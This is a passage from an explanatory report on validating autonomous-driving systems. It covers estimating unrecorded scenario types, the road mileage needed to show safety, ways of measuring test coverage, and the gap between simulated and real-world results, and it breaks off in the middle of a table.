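A single recording is also a poor basis for checking a simulator, so a tester may want to know how much of driving consists of types recorded fewer than two times. *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* analyses a general form of the estimate that covers this. The estimated probability that the next segment is of a type recorded exactly k times is k + 1 times the number of types recorded k + 1 times, divided by the number of observations. If 150 types in the example were recorded twice, the estimated probability that the next segment is of a type recorded exactly once is 2 × 150 / 100,000, or 0.3%. Adding the 0.4% for types never recorded gives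 0.7% for types recorded fewer than two times.

Pal and colleagues generalise this to any minimum number of examples. When they sorted data from wearable motion sensors into narrow types, those with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the total. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions. These figures don't carry over to driving, but they show that a dataset can have very few examples of many types when the types are narrow.

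### A new city, a new season or a finer classification

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the observations are independent and that the next one comes from the same source as the rest. A fleet that has driven only in Phoenix may have recorded almost every local type of segment many times. Its estimate of u would be close to zero, which might be right for Phoenix. If the company then sends the cars to Boston, nothing in the Phoenix recordings shows that the estimate no longer applies. The same problem arises when an estimate based on summer recordings is used in winter.

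A change of driver can matter as much as a change of place. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a car changing lanes into a gap between two others. One version of the driving system moves into the gap and gets too close to the car in front. A more cautious version never changes lanes, so the recorded situation no longer tests what the tester intended. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that each new system needs new test cases. By the same reasoning, an estimate of u from human driving may be wrong for a network that gets into situations human drivers avoid.

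Segments from the same drive aren't independent either. A car that spends a minute on a flooded street produces six segments of flooding. That type then counts as having appeared six times, so it drops out of the estimate even though the fleet has encountered only one flood. This makes the estimate of u too low. Counting separate drives instead of segments would help, but it leaves far fewer observations.

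The choice of types can completely change the estimate of u. If the tester sorts segments only into wet and dry, both types will appear thousands of times and the estimate will be zero. If the tester describes each segment by all 32 attributes in Ul Haq and colleagues' domain model, most of the 100,000 segments may be unique, which would put the estimate close to 100%. Pal and colleagues saw a smaller version of this effect in 1,533 windows of motion data. They first sorted the windows into 14 activities, then added the tilt of the sensor, which gave 44 types, and the intensity of movement, which gave 78. The share of the data in poorly supported types rose as they added these attributes.

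The failure-rate formula holds under all these classifications, but p_in and p_out mean different things in each. With very fine types, most unrecorded segments closely resemble recorded ones, so p_out should be close to p_in and a large u is not a serious concern. With very coarse types, u is small, but "wet" may include a flood unlike anything the network has encountered. The most useful types are those within which the network behaves similarly, but a tester cannot know what they are before testing the network.

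The classification also has to allow for new types. In one driving dataset that Hauer and colleagues used, earlier researchers had defined only six types by hand before assigning the recordings to them, so even a very unusual segment could not be given a new type.

### Asking whether every scenario type has appeared

Hauer and colleagues treat the search for missing types as a version of the coupon collector's problem. In that problem, someone buys football stickers one at a time at random and wants to know how many purchases it will take to get every player. Most of the wait is for the rarest stickers.

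A tester doesn't know how many scenario types exist. Hauer and colleagues therefore take the recorded types and their frequencies and add one imaginary type with a frequency that the tester chooses. They then simulate the sampling many times to find how many samples are needed to include every type, including the imaginary one, in 99% of the runs. If the tester has already recorded more samples than that without finding a new type, there is probably no missing type with that frequency.

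In one example, a fictional company has recorded 50,000 highway scenarios of 45 types. It would need 46,561 samples to catch an extra type that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, so it can consider its list complete down to that frequency. To catch a type ten times rarer, it would need about 513,000 samples, so it would have to keep recording.

The number of known types has almost no effect on how many samples the company would need. With 15 types instead of 45, it would need 45,930 samples instead of 46,561. When the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, the number of samples depends almost entirely on its frequency, so a simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. The probability of missing a type with frequency q in n independent samples is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 1% after about 4.6/q samples, or about 46,000 for a frequency of 1 in 10,000.

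This is narrower than the Good-Turing estimate because it rules out a single type of a stated frequency, whereas u adds up the frequencies of all the missing types, including the very rare ones. Suppose 100 types each make up 1 in 100,000 scenarios. After 50,000 samples, about 61 of them would still be missing, and together they would make up 0.06% of driving. About 30 would have appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate would be 30 divided by 50,000, which is also 0.06%.

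Hauer and colleagues' method also assumes that samples are independent and come from an unchanging source. They point out that more recording in flat areas is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. Three of their four sets of frequencies are invented, so the examples show how the method works but not how many recordings a real company would need.

### Surprises that keep arriving

Recording more will eventually lower u, but how quickly depends on how the missing types are distributed. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. The first has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000 types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

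After a billion miles of testing, a company in either world has met about 1,000 surprises. In the world with 100 types, it has met each type about ten times, and with luck its engineers have fixed them all. In the world with 100,000 types, it has met about 1% of the types. If the engineers fix every one it has met, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

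The company can tell which world it is in by how often types of surprise repeat, but not by the rate of surprises, which is the same in both. In the world with 100 types, almost no type would have appeared only once. In the world with 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their type, so the Good-Turing estimate would be that 99% of future surprises will be of a type the company has not seen before.

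Statisticians say the second world has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if the tail is heavy enough, a company that drives, waits for failures and fixes them may never reach an acceptable level of safety. Whether real roads have such a tail is an empirical question, and his slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) offers some indirect support. It fits a single power law, a curve that falls off slowly towards extreme values, to driving data from several continents, and reports a good fit even for rare safety-critical events. But the power law describes how drivers behave, and a count of the different types of surprise would be more direct evidence.

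Koopman is more definite in his 2026 essay, writing that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many edge cases to catch them all. He thinks the question is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk tolerable, and that doing so is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. One reason he gives is that the world keeps changing, so new types of edge case appear while engineers are still fixing old ones.

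A better simulator doesn't shorten the search for types of events that haven't been recorded. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that even a perfect simulator leaves open which events to simulate. Testers can simulate a known rare event without waiting for it to happen again, but someone must first discover that it exists and matters. Simulation does make the search cheaper in one way, because ordinary cars with human drivers can do much of the recording.

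### How many miles it takes to count failures

Road testing avoids the problem of classification. A car that drives at random in its intended conditions meets recorded and unrecorded types as often as they really occur, so its failures measure p directly. The drawback is the distance required. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to compare automated cars with human drivers in the United States, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

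If a car has a probability F of a fatality in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. At the human fatality rate, this chance falls to 5% after 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the same calculation as for a missing scenario type, with a fatality in place of the type.

The figure assumes that no one dies during the test. If the test plan allowed for one death, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. More precise claims take much longer, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

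| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is in fact 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

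The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed, and more miles help only by producing more failures. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, whatever the rate is. Even in a perfectly accurate restricted simulator, if p_in is 1 in 100,000, a tester who picks segments at random has to simulate about 9.6 million of them to see 96 failures.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that rarity makes training harder, as well as testing. A network learns by averaging many small corrections, one from each piece of training data. Suppose only safety-critical events, a fraction ρ of the data, provide useful corrections, and those from ordinary driving are noise that averages out to zero. If the ordinary corrections are as large as the critical ones, the average over all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance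 of one that sets the ordinary corrections to zero. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times higher, and the network would need correspondingly more data to learn which way to adjust.

Discarding ordinary driving would solve this if engineers knew which events were critical. Liu and Feng say that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses that it handled well. They add that critical events can arise in a vast number of ways because driving involves so many variables. This variety also limits importance sampling, which simulates dangerous events more often than they occur and corrects for the difference afterwards.

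*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) disputes the mileage figures from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo because all three used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is weak against RAND's estimates of billions of miles, since Kalra and Paddock used the normal approximation only for more than 30 expected failures. Their figure of 275 million miles doesn't depend on it.

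A more practical objection concerns the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) quotes an exchange between two other members, Derek Jones and Lorenzo Strigini. Jones called the 400 years that 100 cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would do it in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to be allowed on the roads in large numbers, and that a company can't answer that by first putting 100,000 cars on the roads. He prefers to ask how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence engineers had beforehand. On that approach, simulation and road testing support each other, but strong claims remain hard to prove because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

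In the same discussion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) called the calculation dated. Any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles already driven, and the human rate is hard to determine. These objections make the problem harder because fewer miles count. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the required road driving and found that none could fully replace it. They judged that driving the distance in simulation instead was not yet a usable method.

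Large fleets have since made part of the comparison possible. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about 3 such crashes instead of 58. A difference this large becomes statistically significant after far fewer miles than a 20% difference would.

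Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't complete their test. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its figures don't establish a separate death rate, and the miles come from many versions of the software. The miles also provide evidence only about the places where the cars drove. Waymo notes that none of its current cities has appreciable snowfall, so these miles don't measure the failure rate in snow.

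## How coverage is measured, and against what

Testers can't tell from a mileage total which conditions a car never met, so they also use coverage figures. Someone writes a list of conditions, and the coverage figure is the percentage of them that the car has met. Even at 100% coverage, testers learn nothing about conditions missing from the list.

Changing the list of scenario categories can change the coverage figure without any new driving. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp searched more than 40,000 km of German motorway driving, filmed by drones, for ten categories of scenario, such as another car cutting in. At least one category applied about 75% of the time. The rest of the time, there were no nearby vehicles or they were doing nothing on the list. Adding an eleventh category, for driving with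 no vehicle ahead, would have raised the figure to 100%. Replacing all ten with two categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, would also have raised it to 100%.

Like earlier researchers, De Gelder and colleagues want coverage to be a percentage that testers can realistically bring to 100%. This rules out counts with no upper limit, such as kilometres driven, and favours lists short enough to complete.

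Some lists include items that aren't driving conditions. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates scenario generators on six equally weighted dimensions, including road types, vulnerable road users and regional traffic rules. The six also include the user's control over the scenarios, but not weather. Ratings on each dimension range from 0.10 to 1.00, so a generator with the lowest rating on all six still has a coverage score of 10%.

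### Single attributes and pairs

The simplest measure considers one attribute at a time. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, define it as

coverage of an attribute = number of its listed values that appear in the tests / number of its listed values.

If a simulator offers sun, rain, snow and fog, and the tests used only sun and rain, the coverage of weather is 50%. (For generative simulators, they also separate the conditions a tester requested from those that appeared and those that provided valid evidence.)

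A network may handle snow and darkness separately but fail when they occur together, so testers also count combinations. Simos, Kleine and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk After Testing*, give an example with four tests and four yes-or-no variables. Here it is with driving conditions in place of their letters:

| Test | Snow | Night | Curve | Car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
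| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Every attribute takes both of its values, so single-attribute coverage is 100%. But both night tests are on a curve and both day tests are on a straight road. If the network leaves its lane in tests 2 and 4, the tester can't tell whether the darkness or the curve was responsible.

Pairwise coverage reveals this problem. Each pair of attributes has four possible combinations of values:

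| Pair | Combinations tested, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Snow and night | 3 |
| Snow and curve | 3 |
| Snow and car ahead | 3 |
| Night and curve | 2 |
| Night and car ahead | 4 |
| Curve and car ahead | 4 |

The tests include 19 of the 24 combinations, or 79%. Simos and colleagues call this total coverage. They also define simple coverage, which counts only the pairs whose four combinations are all tested. By that measure, the same tests cover two of the six pairs, or 33%. Either figure could appear in a safety report as "pairwise coverage".

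Two more tests would bring both figures to 100%: snow at night on a straight road with no car ahead, and snow by day on a curve. The six tests would still not include snow on a curve at night, because that is a combination of three values, and no number of tests with these four attributes would include fog.

Even a large set of tests may not cover every pair of values. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* examined 7,489 tests that engineers had carefully written for a spacecraft's software, which had 82 variables. The tests covered every combination of values for only 82% of the pairs of variables.

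### Larger combinations and continuous values

The US standards agency NIST recommends testing combinations of five to seven factors. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* bases this on research in which all or nearly all failures involved no more than six. Its example is a fatal crash in which a car in autonomous mode hit a truck. Four factors had to coincide: the truck's white color, its height, its angle to the car, and the bright sky behind it. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures, but warns that a fault may need more.

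It is unclear whether these limits apply to neural networks. NIST notes that a network's behaviour depends on its training data, rather than on programmed logic as in conventional software. An image may also contain many more relevant details than a program has settings. Testing every four-way combination of attributes would catch the truck crash only if the attributes included the colour of trucks and the brightness of the sky.

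The number of tests needed is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, give a formula for N attributes with two values each. To include every combination of any k attributes with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run

2ᵏ × (k ln N − ln δ)

random tests. For combinations of six among 32 attributes, with a probability of 99%, this comes to about 1,630 tests. At 20 minutes per test, they would take one computer about 23 days, compared with more than 160,000 years for all combinations of the 32 attributes. So few tests are enough because each one includes a combination from every group of six attributes, and there are 906,192 such groups. More values per attribute make the task much harder. With four values each, the same reasoning gives about 109,000 tests, or four years.

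Some combinations are impossible, and leaving them in the denominator would make 100% coverage unreachable. *ComOpT* (2021), an open-source testing tool, lets testers exclude such combinations and then suggests the tests that would add the most coverage. Its developers used it to test Baidu's Apollo driving software and found that Apollo could hit crossing pedestrians and sometimes failed to make simple right turns. But a mistaken exclusion removes a real condition from both the tests and the denominator. For example, a rule against snow on trees in full leaf would leave out a late spring snowfall.

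Attributes such as fog density can take infinitely many values, so coverage can't be measured as the fraction of values tested. Majumdar and colleagues instead measure dispersion, the size of the largest region that contains no test. Smaller dispersion means better coverage. If density runs from 0 to 1 and the tests use 0, 0.5 and 0.6, the largest gap is 0.5, between the first two. With two attributes, the gap is the largest empty rectangle. The tester still chooses the range of each attribute. In one of their examples, the light level varies from 0.2 to 1.0 and the fog density stays at zero, so neither deep darkness nor fog would count as a gap.

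Even complete combinatorial coverage doesn't provide a failure rate, because that also depends on how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes assigning a probability to each condition on the list and choosing tests in proportion to those probabilities. This accounts for how often the listed conditions occur, but the total probability of conditions missing from the list still has to be estimated another way.

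### Categories of scenario

Instead of combining individual attributes, a tester can sort whole scenarios into categories and count how many categories the tests include. One common starting point is a six-layer model from the German research project PEGASUS. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) describes the layers as follows:

1. The geometry and other characteristics of the road
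2. Traffic infrastructure
3. Temporary changes, such as movable barriers
4. Vehicles, pedestrians and other moving objects
5. Environmental conditions, such as weather
6. Digital information, such as maps and messages between vehicles

The layers are only headings, so to calculate coverage, someone must list the entries under each one and decide which combinations form a category. The fourth layer could include the jet fighters that cross the road in Koopman's example, but they count in the denominator only if someone thinks to list them.

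The model has also changed. PEGASUS developed it for highways, and *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) extended it to cities by adding roadside structures, more types of moving object and traffic light states. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes the second layer of the urban version as containing roadside structures. A set of scenarios that covers everything on a list based on the highway version could be incomplete under the urban one.

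De Gelder and colleagues' most detailed measure combines categories with tags, which describe features such as a truck nearby or a vehicle alongside. The tester decides how many examples, n, each combination of tag and category should have. If N is the number found for a given combination, then

coverage = sum of min(n, N) over all combinations / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

The minimum prevents common scenarios from making up for rare ones. The motorway recordings contain 102,308 scenarios of following a car at a steady speed, but no combination can contribute more than n to the sum.

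Ten categories and 18 tags gave 180 combinations. Coverage was 100% when n was 10 and, calculated from the counts, about 97% when n was 100. The rarest combination, in which the ego vehicle changed lanes in front of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moved to the right, had only 12 examples. These show that the situation occurs but give only a rough idea of how it varies, so whether 12 is enough depends on the purpose.

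All of these counts rely on correct labels. De Gelder and colleagues warn that coverage will look too high if the software detects scenarios that aren't there.

Labelling is expensive, and Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) tried to make it cheaper in *SCOUT*. They started with 95 types of conflict between road users, or between a driver and the road, from a large study of human driving in the United States. They used 68, leaving out reversing and single-vehicle events such as running off the road. A driving system could therefore run off the road repeatedly without adding to the coverage of the 68 types.

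The researchers had 90,000 short scenes from the fleet of the self-driving company Nuro. A largely automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them. The researchers used some of these to train a vision-language model, a large network that processes both images and text. This model then labelled the other 80,000. They trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from data the driving system had already computed from its sensors. SCOUT takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

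SCOUT's average F1 score, which combines missed conflicts and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.80, against 0.84 for the large model. This makes it useful for finding scenes to examine more closely, but less suitable for deciding that a rare type is covered. About 18% of its positive labels were wrong on average, and a single wrong label is enough to mark a type as covered when it never occurred. Yildiz and colleagues report the labelling's accuracy and speed, but not what percentage of the 68 types Nuro's fleet had covered.

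### Counting neurons

Testers can measure coverage of conventional software against the program itself, for example by calculating the share of its lines of code that the tests ran. This measure is little help with a neural network, because processing a single image typically runs all of its code.

Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron in this sense is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. Then

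neuron coverage = number of activated neurons / number of neurons in the network.

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes a finer version of neuron coverage. It divides the range of outputs each neuron produced during training into equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

*DeepTest* (2017) applied neuron coverage to steering networks. It found that coverage was related to the steering angle, though not in every part of every network, and concluded that searching for images that raise coverage could help find unusual failures.

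But neuron coverage is measured against the neurons in a network, not the conditions on real roads. If a network has never learned to tell a flooded road from a wet one, both activate much the same neurons, so testing it on a flooded road after a wet one adds almost nothing to coverage. The flooded road may still be the most important test, because the danger is that the network can't tell the two apart. An image of random noise may increase coverage by activating new neurons, even though it doesn't resemble any road. The same images can also produce different coverage figures for two networks, or for one network before and after retraining.

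The evidence that higher neuron coverage leads to better networks is also weak. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compared networks retrained on two sets of images. Both sets were altered to cause mistakes, and one was also designed to raise neuron coverage. The paper found no significant difference in the networks' quality. NIST considers it "far from clear" that neuron coverage has a significant relationship with safety. A tester might still use neuron coverage to find parts of a network that the tests never exercise.

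### Turning traffic into graphs

A list of attributes can record that a scene contains five cars without recording how they are arranged. A graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines, can describe the arrangement. *S3C Spatial Semantic Scene Coverage for Autonomous Vehicles* uses such graphs to measure what a dataset covers. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) used them in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* to compare simulated traffic with real traffic.

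They first turn the map into a graph in which each point is a section of lane. A line between two sections means that one continues into the other, that they run side by side in the same direction, or that they run in opposite directions.

They then make a second graph for each moment, whose points are road users. For each pair, the program searches the map for a route between their lanes. If the route only follows lanes forward, one vehicle is leading the other. If it also crosses once into a lane running the same way, they are neighbours, and if it crosses once into an oncoming lane, they are opposite each other. Distance limits exclude irrelevant pairs. For example, an oncoming vehicle is included only if it is within 100 metres ahead or 10 metres behind.

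This produces more lines than necessary, so the program adds them in order of importance, starting with leading vehicles, then neighbours, then oncoming traffic. It skips a line if a short chain of existing lines already connects the two vehicles. In a queue of three cars, for example, the program draws no line between the first and third because both connect to the second.

Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 archetypes, small graphs of typical situations with two to five road users. One represents a car with a second car ahead of it and a third in the next lane. A scene contains an archetype if some of its road users have the same pattern of relationships, whatever else is happening around them. Some archetypes also require the vehicles to be at an intersection.

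The 18 archetypes are another hand-written list. Mühlenstädt and Bause report that the archetypes covered 62% of the points, which represent road users, in the real and simulated graphs combined, so more than a third matched none of them.

### Comparing CARLA with real traffic

The real scenes came from Argoverse 2.0, a set of recordings made by self-driving test cars in six US cities. Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 17,000 of its 250,000 scenes with 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. Each scene in both sets lasts 11 seconds.

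| Archetype | Share of Argoverse scenes | Share of CARLA scenes | Argoverse minus CARLA, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-actor cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% | 7.9 |
| Three actors with oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% | 6.5 |
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% | −10.5 |

At intersections, the four-actor cut-out pattern, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, was about 27 times as common in the real scenes as in the simulated ones.

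Mühlenstädt and Bause attribute the larger share of simple following in CARLA to an emphasis on highway driving. Thin traffic could also explain it, because they counted two-vehicle archetypes only when the two vehicles were isolated from others, and thin traffic would produce more isolated pairs on any kind of road.

CARLA also had gaps that a count of archetypes alone would have missed, because they fell within archetypes that both datasets contained. These gaps were speeds that were reasonably common in Argoverse but less than 15% as common in CARLA. For example, when a vehicle had one car ahead and another in the next lane, CARLA had too few neighbouring cars travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second (43 to 54 km/h).

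The largest reported gaps are in how often patterns appear together. Following and overtaking occur together in 15.2% of Argoverse scenes but only 1.8% of CARLA scenes. However, Mühlenstädt and Bause's list of 18 archetypes doesn't include overtaking, or the merging and crossing that feature in the next two largest gaps, so it is hard to know exactly what was counted.

Mühlenstädt and Bause generated the CARLA scenes by running a script that put between 20 and 60 vehicles into each simulation, across six of CARLA's ready-made towns. The vehicles varied in preferred speed, following distance and tendency to change lanes, and the script added random slowdowns and other changes in behaviour. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe the result as "rather randomly generated".

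The gaps therefore show what this script sampled, not what CARLA can produce. Even the rarest pattern in the table appeared in 0.3% of the simulated scenes, or about six of them, so CARLA can produce it. A tester could create more examples by deliberately placing four vehicles at an intersection. Mühlenstädt and Bause go too far when they conclude that CARLA "fails to generate realistic combinations" of archetypes. Finding out what CARLA cannot produce would require trying to rebuild real scenes in it.

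The comparison is still useful to anyone who relies on random traffic, because running a script like this one for longer would produce more cut-outs at intersections without increasing their share of the tests.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also tried a method that doesn't need archetypes. They trained a network to convert each graph into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers that represents a point in space. During training, the network saw two slightly altered copies of each graph, with changed speeds and distances and some lines missing, and learned to place them close together and away from other graphs. Similar scenes should then be near each other. A tester could look for regions with many real scenes and no simulated ones, or calculate

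coverage = number of real scenes with a simulated scene within distance r / number of real scenes.

This method doesn't require a list of scene types, but it does require choosing r, and a large enough r makes coverage 100%. Mühlenstädt and Bause suggest checking for empty regions but do not report a coverage figure. The choice of information in the graph matters just as much. Their graph includes the type and speed of each road user but not the weather, so the same traffic would have the same embedding in sunshine and in a blizzard.

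### Deciding when coverage is enough

Companies that test driving systems have no agreed standard for how much coverage is enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The participants described many ways to add scenarios, including road data and AI-generated combinations, but no established method for deciding when their scenarios had enough coverage or realism.

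Companies combine several criteria. Some set targets for coverage or mileage, or keep driving until the system's behaviour stays consistent with expectations. Two participants said they relied partly on engineering experience when the boundary was unclear, and two mentioned limits on time and equipment. One participant, whose company organises its evidence into a formal safety argument, still found it difficult to define "safe enough" in the argument's top-level claim.

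Song and colleagues conducted only nine interviews and recruited seven of the participants through their own contacts, so they could have missed a company with a better method. But most of the companies were large vehicle manufacturers, which would have good reason to use an established method if one existed. De Gelder and colleagues also leave the appropriate level of coverage to future research.

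Standards and regulations require developers to consider coverage, but largely leave them to choose what to measure it against. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. It classes scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and requires developers to show that the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, is acceptable. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's aim as testing all relevant scenarios, especially the critical ones, but developers have to work out which scenarios are relevant.

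ISO 34502 provides a process for evaluating safety with scenarios on limited-access highways. It focuses on reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios, which reduces the set that coverage is measured against, but someone still has to judge what is foreseeable. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The developer has to justify the coverage of the operational design domain as part of that argument, but the standard doesn't prescribe a particular set of tests or a pass mark.

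In 2021, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles proposed a framework for approving them that combines several kinds of assessment. According to de Gelder and colleagues, the framework requires test scenarios to cover the operational design domain adequately. European Union rules require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use as evidence.

The manufacturer writes the list of conditions that make up the operational design domain. A car may meet conditions outside it, such as sudden fog on a road that was clear when the journey began. De Gelder and colleagues point out that the car must handle the conditions it actually encounters, which the standard ISO 34503 calls the target operational domain. They leave open how to measure the share of that domain that the list includes.

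## What realism means and whether simulated results hold on the road

A coverage figure counts a condition as tested even if the simulator reproduced it badly. If simulated fog hides nothing from the camera, a test in that fog raises the figure for weather coverage but gives no evidence about driving in real fog.

### Four kinds of realism

A simulator has to imitate at least four things: what the sensors record, how the car responds to steering and braking, how other road users behave, and the scenario (the combination of road, weather and events).

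A simulation can look realistic even when the events in it are physically impossible. In a photorealistic street scene at dusk, a cyclist riding at 25 km/h might stop within half a metre, which takes a deceleration of about five times gravity, more than any bicycle can manage. A simulation that shows only grey boxes on a flat plane can still have the box in front brake as hard as ordinary cars do every day in emergencies. The boxes would be useless for testing a lane-keeping network that steers from camera images. They might be a good test of planning software that receives the positions of other vehicles as numbers, although that test would not measure errors in detecting those vehicles.

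A simulated test should give the same result as the same test on the road. An inaccuracy in the simulator matters only if it changes the system's driving enough to turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe this as a causal chain and ask for evidence at each step. They point out that better images may not change the driving, while a small timing error can change the result when a car only just stops in time.

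Suppose a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h takes half a second to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 20.7 metres to stop, so it passes the test if the obstacle is 21 metres away. If the real brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones, the real car needs 22.1 metres and hits the obstacle. The same error would not change the result if the obstacle were 40 metres away.

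In this example, the simulated test is easier than the real one, which leads to false confidence because the car passes in simulation but would fail on the road. The opposite error is a false alarm, a simulated failure that would not happen on the road. Chauffeur's larger steering errors on simulated images could lead to false alarms. Some false alarms are artifacts, but others come from chance variation between runs or from differences in how testers set up the simulated and real tests.

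False confidence can put a dangerous car on the road, while a false alarm sends engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Testers can reduce false confidence with a stricter pass mark, such as requiring the car to stop two metres short of the obstacle, but more safe cars will then fail.

### What 235 studies measured

In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues published a survey of research on the reality gap in testing automated driving. They searched the Scopus academic database and found 4,195 works from 2018 onwards. They kept 235 studies after removing 1,009 works whose peer review they could not verify, 2,899 that did not address the gap in testing, and 52 that were themselves surveys.

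Of these, 76% try to narrow the gap and 94% report some form of validation or measurement. The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it includes almost any kind of check. The researchers sorted the main measurements into four families:

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, or how well a network detects objects in it | 107 |
| The driving system's behaviour, such as its speed or path | 96 |
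| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one family, and three used all four. A study that measures only images cannot show whether a difference between simulated and real images affects the driving. Even a study that measures both images and driving may not connect them, and the researchers could not determine how many did. Only eight studies reported how often the system passed or failed, or how often it disengaged.

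In the survey, 157 studies generated test scenarios in simulation, 73 reconstructed them from real-world data, and 63 used recordings. Many studies used more than one source. A generated scenario may have no real counterpart until someone stages it with a real car.

Running more simulations does not solve this problem. If the simulated brakes work better than the real ones, a thousand passes all share the same error. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to run matching tests in simulation and reality and publish how often each combination of pass and fail occurs. Their survey covers only peer-reviewed work, so companies may have made such comparisons that it does not include.

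### Two simulators and a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulator that reproduces one particular vehicle. Many testing companies have no access to one and use general-purpose simulators instead. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested whether two general-purpose simulators together predict failures in a digital twin better than either does alone. They call such a pair digital siblings.

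The researchers chose BeamNG and Udacity's simulator because their physics differ. BeamNG treats a car as a set of mass points joined by springs, so the car can deform, while Udacity's simulator treats it as a rigid body. Simulators that work differently may be less likely to make the same mistakes.

The researchers tested three lane-keeping networks, NVIDIA's Dave-2 and two entries in the Udacity competition, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained one version of each network on simulated images and another on images that CycleGAN had redrawn to look real. A search program generated 10,260 test roads across the six versions, and a network failed a test if the car left its lane.

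They then grouped the roads by their number of turns and the sharpness of their curves, and calculated how often each network failed in each group. To combine the simulators, they multiplied the two failure rates. For example, Dave-2 failed on some roads with three fairly sharp turns in Udacity's simulator but never in BeamNG, so the product was zero. This removed a false alarm, because the network never failed on those roads in the digital twin.

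The table shows how closely each set of failure rates correlated with those in the twin, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Network and type of training image | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
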